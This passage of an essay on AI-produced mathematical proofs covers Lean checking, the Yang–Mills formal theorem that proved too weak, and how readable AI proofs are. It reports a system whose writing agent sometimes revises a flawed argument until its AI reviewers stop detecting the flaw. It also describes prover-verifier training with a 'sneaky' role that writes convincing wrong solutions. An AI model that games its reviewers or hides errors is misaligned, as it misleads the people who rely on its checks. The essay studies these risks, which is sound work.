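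*1 147 pages d'une complexité « redoutable »* (Lausson, 2026) reports that the written proof was 1,147 pages long and that the committee refused to publish it before checking it, although mathematicians wanted it released. In the second statement of *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), dated 3 November, the committee members say they were concentrating on the Lean proof. They were checking that its definitions and statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and that it agreed with the written version.

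By 25 November, Douglas and colleagues had found that the formal theorem OpenAI offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak". It did not establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. OpenAI's construction had therefore been sound, but the original theorem could not have shown this, no matter how many kernels accepted it.

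The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on. No proof checker could have detected this. Lean's kernel, for example, checks that every fact used in a proof is justified, and a proof that credits nobody can still pass.

The committee members thought both problems justified holding back AI proofs for a short, fixed period, so that each could be published with an account of what it establishes. But they also thought physicists as a whole should decide such a policy, and they would not delay further releases in the meantime. On 25 November they published the rest of OpenAI's material, marking each item as unassessed.

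### Trusting the check instead of the author

Claude helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the kernels that accepted it. People can still believe the theorem without trusting Claude, because other people's kernels also accepted the proof and anyone can rerun them. The same approach could help people oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. If an AI can prove that a program meets a written requirement, its overseers do not have to follow the proof or know the AI's intentions.

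Overseers do have to get the requirement right. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was already in Mathlib, but for Yang–Mills theory OpenAI supplied both the formal theorem and its proof, and it took outside experts to notice that the theorem was too weak. An overseer who lets the AI write the requirement needs to read it as carefully as those experts did. For much of what people want from AI, including fair credit to earlier authors, nobody has yet written a requirement that a kernel could check.

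## Whether people can read and use the results

Lean can certify a theorem that nobody understands. Knowing that a theorem is true, following its proof and learning something reusable from it are different things. For example, the first n odd numbers add up to n² (1 + 3 + 5 = 9). A reader who trusts Lean can know this just because Lean accepted a proof. A reader who follows the usual proof sees that adding the next odd number, 2n + 1, turns n² into (n + 1)². A reader who pictures the numbers as pebbles can also see that each new odd number forms an L-shaped border that turns one square into the next, and can reuse the idea for cubes. Layers of 1, 7, 19 and 37 pebbles build a 4 × 4 × 4 cube, so those numbers add up to 64.

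For a few days in November, mathematicians had little more than the verdict on the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians make new discoveries partly by reusing ideas from old proofs, so even a certain verdict is less useful to them without a proof they can understand.

### Older arguments about unreadable proofs

Liu recalls that Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-colour theorem started a long debate about whether a proof that no human can survey is a proof. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians expect a proof to be convincing, to have a formal version, and to be surveyable, meaning that a person can take it in and check it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of Appel and Haken's proof, so accepting the theorem meant accepting evidence that a machine had worked properly, as in an experimental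 science. Tymoczko imagined a community that trusts a brilliant mathematician named Simon so completely that "Simon says" becomes an acceptable step in a proof. He thought that trusting a computer looks much the same, although people have better grounds for it.

Independent kernels remove much of the worry about trust, since anyone can rerun them. But Simon's followers would still not know why his theorems are true.

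In the same year, the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading its proof, explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it and using it elsewhere, and that errors tend to surface along the way. They expected formal proofs about computer programs to go without this process, because nobody would want to read or retell them. Mathematicians accepted the Riemann proof within about a day, before anyone had read it through, which counts against part of their argument. People then began simplifying and retelling it almost immediately, but few formal proofs concern a theorem that famous.

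In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that he thought the four-colour controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and arose because people wanted to understand it as well as know that it was true. He compared this to beginners who print a table of the first 10,000 primes and find that they didn't really want it. In his view, mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and theorems are only part of that.

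Thurston's example was the derivative of a function, which people can think of as the slope of a tangent line, a rate of change, the best straight-line approximation, or what a curve looks like under an ever stronger microscope. The differences between these ways of thinking start to disappear when somebody writes down a precise definition. A Lean file can contain that definition and leave out all of them.

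According to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example. He did not want to weaken the standard of proof, and he called the formalization of mathematics by computer a very worthwhile project. But in 1994 he thought formal proofs were still out of reach and mostly irrelevant, because people had good ways of checking one another's ideas.

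Jaffe and Quinn (1994), in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, replied that Thurston had steered the discussion away from honest labelling of what authors had proved and from the goal of a proof in the written record. Hales takes a similar position today. He values mathematics most for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Most people who use a theorem never read its proof, and Thurston himself noted that mathematicians cite papers they have not fully read. A reliable check may be enough for an engineer who needs a bound, or a mathematician who needs one lemma from a distant field, but not for someone who wants to adapt the method to a new problem.

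### Why passing a check can make a proof harder to read

Lean accepts any valid proof, whether it has ten lines or a million, so rewarding a model only for passing Lean's check does not favour clarity. If only a small share of valid proofs are readable, a search that stops at the first valid one will usually end with an unreadable one. AlphaProof's penalty for each tactic favours short proofs, but a short proof can still fail to show why the result is true. For example, the command "by decide" proves that 37 is less than 38 by having the computer work it out.

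Using a language model as a referee can make errors harder to find. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which AI reviewers must approve each report. When the writing agent cannot fix a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps revising until the reviewers can no longer detect the flaws. People also find such arguments hard to untangle. Zheng and colleagues say this is relatively rare.

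In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues measured how training for correctness affects readability. They trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school-level word problems, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became much more accurate, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and later its solutions became largely unintelligible. The researchers gave solutions from different stages of training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each was correct. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that the contractors made nearly twice as many errors on the highly trained model's solutions as on those from less trained versions.

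The researchers then tried to train the model for readability as well. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct, using about a thousandth of the computing power. The large model, called the prover, had to write solutions that the verifier would judge correct. In its "helpful" role the solutions had to be right, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. The researchers then retrained the verifier with the new solutions included, and repeated the process for several rounds.

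In the version that worked best, the reward depended on how far the verifier's score for a solution was above or below the average for the batch:

| Solution | Reward in the helpful role | Reward in the sneaky role |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, scoring 0.8 above average | +0.8 | −0.8 |
| Wrong, scoring 0.8 above average | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Correct or wrong, scoring below average | −1 | −1 |

The penalty in the last row encourages clear solutions, because a correct solution still earns −1 if the small verifier scores it as unconvincing. The sneaky role keeps the verifier from rewarding polish alone.

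By the end, the contractors could judge the helpful solutions as accurately as those from the original model. OpenAI says the method kept half of the accuracy gain from training for correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call the lost half a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) later summarizes the result as 60% accuracy with the game and 80% without it.

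The size of the verifier mattered. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller still. When it was as large as the prover, the prover solved problems well but its solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but the reason may also be that a verifier as capable as the prover can follow arguments that would lose a weaker reader. In Rethlas, the verifier is about as strong as the model that writes the proofs, and Lean can check a formal proof however hard it is for people to follow.

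These experiments use easy problems with known answers, and a solution counts as legible if a hurried person can tell whether it is right. A solution could pass that test without teaching the reader anything. The contractors also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions over the rounds, though this finding comes from a pilot study that the researchers say may be flawed. A model that has learned to write convincingly could be dangerous if its goal is to mislead.

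#### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee avoided most of the accuracy loss that comes from training a model to write checkable solutions by dividing the work between two models. The solver was trained only to get correct answers. The translator rewrote each solution so that a small verifier could check it, without changing the answer. The translator lost reward if it made a wrong answer look convincing.

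| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 test problems |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| One model trained to solve and convince at once | 22.3% |

The low score in the last row may have another cause, since that model had no chance to reason privately before writing its solution. Kim and Lee observed that translation made the text shorter and better organised, but they did not test the translations on people. Their translator had to preserve only the final answer, whereas someone rewriting a research proof has to preserve the argument or find a new one.

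The experiment nevertheless suggests that a system can both find answers and explain them if it does the explaining afterward, as a separate task. The Riemann proof was also rewritten after it was found, and mathematicians wrote their exposition of the unit distance disproof after the disproof was found.

### What readers say about recent proofs

In October 2026, seven mathematicians with long experience of Lean called the mathematics in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts astonishing and important, but most of the written proofs "impenetrable" (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026, *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*). They add that many written proofs differ from their Lean versions in subtle or significant ways, so a reader who gets stuck cannot always turn to the code.

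A post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) likewise describes most or all of the papers as hard to read, even for experts. But a colleague of the post's author asked Claude for a better version of one paper, apparently about the Unique Games Conjecture in complexity theory, and got one. The author asks why OpenAI had not done the same. This is a single case, and a better-written version may still not be a good explanation, but it suggests that some of the difficulty came from a lack of effort.

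Other proofs look readable but teach little. In *Even more on AI and math*, a mathematician describes receiving an AI proof of a problem that they had failed to solve and had since given to several other people. The mathematician suspected that the proof was correct, mostly from questioning AI models about it repeatedly, but thought it would be easier to prove the result again than to work through the text. The proof was well written on the surface, but it introduced a lot of notation and gave little intuition. The most useful thing the mathematician learned from it was which way the problem would turn out.

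An unreadable paper can also delay other people's research. One respondent to a survey of young mathematicians needed to understand a fully AI-generated paper to avoid repeating its work, but could not understand even the statement of the main theorem. None of the human authors could clarify it, and the project had been stalled for several weeks.

OpenAI and Anthropic have produced clearer work too. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's unit distance result and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the zeta function because both added to people's understanding and other mathematicians then built on them.

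### The sphere-packing code

Mathematicians also read formal code, because they reuse its definitions and lemmas. In 2016 Maryna Viazovska found the densest way to pack equal spheres in eight-dimensional space, and she and four colleagues soon solved the 24-dimensional case. She and Sidharth Hariharan, then a master's student, decided to put the proofs into Lean, according to Scientific American's *What happens when AI starts checking mathematicians’ work*. In June 2025 their team split the work into many small tasks and opened the project to volunteers.

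Math Inc. shared some formalized pieces with Hariharan's team that autumn and then stopped communicating. In early 2026 its AI system, Gauss, produced the whole formalization of the eight-dimensional case. The team had planned to use part of the work for a student's thesis. Auguste Poiroux of Math Inc. said that in the excitement the company had not fully considered the consequences.

According to Avigad and colleagues, the original team found that cleaning up the AI's code was not worth the effort. They threw it away and continued with their own version, still with plenty of help from AI. Nobody doubted that the code was correct, but it was a poor basis for further work.

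For the 24-dimensional proof, Hales reports that Gauss generated about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. Scientific American gives about 120,000, possibly because it counted a different version or counted lines differently. Few people would choose to read even 200,000 lines, and the shorter proof is not necessarily clearer, because pruning can replace ten understandable steps with one opaque command.

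Avigad and colleagues use this history to argue against formalizing all of mathematics as fast as possible. In their view, when a theorem is not seriously in doubt, a formal proof is valuable only if people can use it, for example to generalise the theorem or connect it to another field. For this reason, they expect Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem to have little lasting value. They fear that a rushed project would spend millions of dollars on libraries nobody uses, discourage good research, and make it harder to start a better project later.

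They may be too pessimistic in fearing that a bad first formalization will block a good one. Five weeks after they published that concern, Alpöge released his enormous Riemann archive, and a far shorter version replaced it within days. But the Riemann hypothesis attracted people with time, skill and computing power, and an ordinary theorem may never get a second version.

Avigad and colleagues want a large formal library and think it would help AI systems make discoveries. They imagine AI writing formal proofs as it works and using Lean to discard false steps immediately. To support this, the library needs well-chosen definitions that apply to new problems. If they are right, writing readable code now will make combined systems better at finding proofs later, but nobody has yet tested this by giving the same model a good library and a bad one.

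### What users report

To keep its user informed while it works, the AI co-mathematician puts its results in a working paper whose margin notes record where each claim came from and which parts the reviewers disputed. Google DeepMind gave the system to a small number of mathematicians. Zheng and colleagues describe three successes in detail, but they chose these cases themselves and say that other users found the system less effective.

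Marc Lackenby used it on a question about finite groups. Mathematicians can describe a group by generators and equations between them. For example, a generator a with the equation a⁵ = 1 gives a group of five elements, but without the equation, the powers of a never repeat, so the group is infinite. The question was whether every finite group has a description in which removing any one equation makes the group infinite.

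The system returned an argument that one of its own reviewers had marked as wrong. Lackenby read it and found "a really, really clever proof strategy". He then read the reviewer's objection and realised that he knew how to fill the gap. With his correction, the system wrote a complete proof that the answer is yes. If the system had reported only that the argument was rejected, Lackenby would have seen neither the strategy nor the gap.

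The other two reports are less dramatic. Gergely Bérczi, who was working on conjectures about a family of coefficients, noticed a key insight in a proof because of a margin note. Semon Rezchikov got a lemma he needed and ranked the system's proof style above that of any other model he had used. He also said the system helped him abandon a dead end he could easily have spent a week on.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, the system solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), compared with 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it runs on. Gemini alone could run Python but had a token limit, which the full system did not, so the difference cannot be attributed entirely to the system's reviewers.

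Zheng and colleagues warn that mathematicians tend to associate good typesetting with rigour. AI systems typeset perfectly whether or not the argument is right. A system can take minutes to write a 20-page proof that an expert needs days to check, so the extra work caused by an unclear proof falls mostly on referees, who are usually volunteers.

#### Checking one's own papers

Lean can help authors understand their own work. Mitchell Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* about taking about ten hours of Lean classes in late 2025 and probably being the worst student there. In February 2026 a co-author suggested trying language models, and within a month they had formalized two of their joint papers in Lean. More than a dozen colleagues have since done the same.

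Taylor works on partial differential equations, where a paper of over 100 pages may have five or six parts that must fit together at the end. Checking each part formally lets the authors take more risks with the next, because they no longer worry that an early mistake will ruin the paper. Taylor lets AI write all the code when the goal is to confirm quickly that a theorem is right, but guides the definitions and statements personally when exploring how a proof or a field fits together. Taylor thinks the deepest understanding comes when a person leads the whole formalization to Mathlib's standard, because this requires looking for the best way to state the theorem and the most efficient way to prove it.

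This is one enthusiast's account, with no comparison group. It describes authors who already understood their own arguments, so it doesn't show how well someone new to an argument could learn it from Lean code.

#### Young mathematicians

Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 people from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdoctoral researchers. The online form was open from 17 September to 8 October and spread through department mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth. The organisers call the survey an informal temperature check, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Almost all the answers came before OpenAI's October release.

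Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. These are intentions, and AI may not be the only cause. But young researchers do much of the explaining in mathematics, through seminars, lecture notes and first papers, so if they leave, there could be fewer people to explain proofs just as more proofs need explaining. If AI finds the proofs and Lean does much of the checking, explanation may become the slowest stage of research.

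Brandenberger and colleagues published a random selection of about half the written comments. One respondent compared an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is solid, but the person crossing has never touched the rock of the valley or learned why the bridge had to be there. Another respondent had started asking AI to digest papers step by step and found it harder each time to go back to reading them unaided. But a third understood papers much faster because AI could usually answer questions without their having to wait for an adviser. A fourth had used AI to solve several research questions and was excited to understand the solutions, but missed the struggle. The comments show a range of experiences but cannot establish which are more common.

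### Whether the problem will last

Human mathematicians also write proofs that few people can read. Early in his career, Thurston proved major theorems about foliations and wrote them up in a style he called conventional and formidable. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field. Graduate students heard that he was "cleaning it out", although many interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed the difficulty of entering the field and his own failure to see that other people wanted understanding and credit as well as answers. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he sent informal notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Even with these notes, seminar participants could spend three weeks on the details of a single section.

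Earlier first proofs have also been hard to follow, and they often become easier once people work on them. AI can now do some of that work. It has already helped to shorten and explain the Riemann proof, and Kim and Lee's translator suggests that developers could train models specifically to explain proofs. Liu still lists clearer writing by agents as an unsolved problem, but OpenAI and its competitors have had much less reason to work on explanation than on proving famous theorems.

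Some proofs may stay unreadable because no simpler proof exists or because no one has found one. In 1997, two decades after Appel and Haken's proof of the four-colour theorem, Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a much simpler one, but it still relied on a computer to check 633 configurations. Better writing cannot help much when an argument consists of hundreds of unrelated cases.

Limited human attention is likely to affect far more results. At two days per manuscript, one specialist would need more than six years to read all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts. A hundred specialists could finish in about three weeks, but they would have to repeat the work for every new release. AI summaries would speed up the reading but wouldn't give the specialists more hours to think.

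Credit also goes mainly to whoever proves a theorem first. Thurston complained about this long before language models. Liu argues that the people who understand an AI-assisted proof and explain it to others contribute more to human understanding than those who obtain it. If departments hired and promoted people for explaining proofs, more people would write readable versions.

An important proof that is unreadable at first will therefore probably become readable, but a large and growing stock of correct results that nobody has studied seems likely to remain. Somebody could test this in October 2027 by counting how many of the 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release have an explanation that a specialist can follow, and how many have led to a new theorem by someone else.
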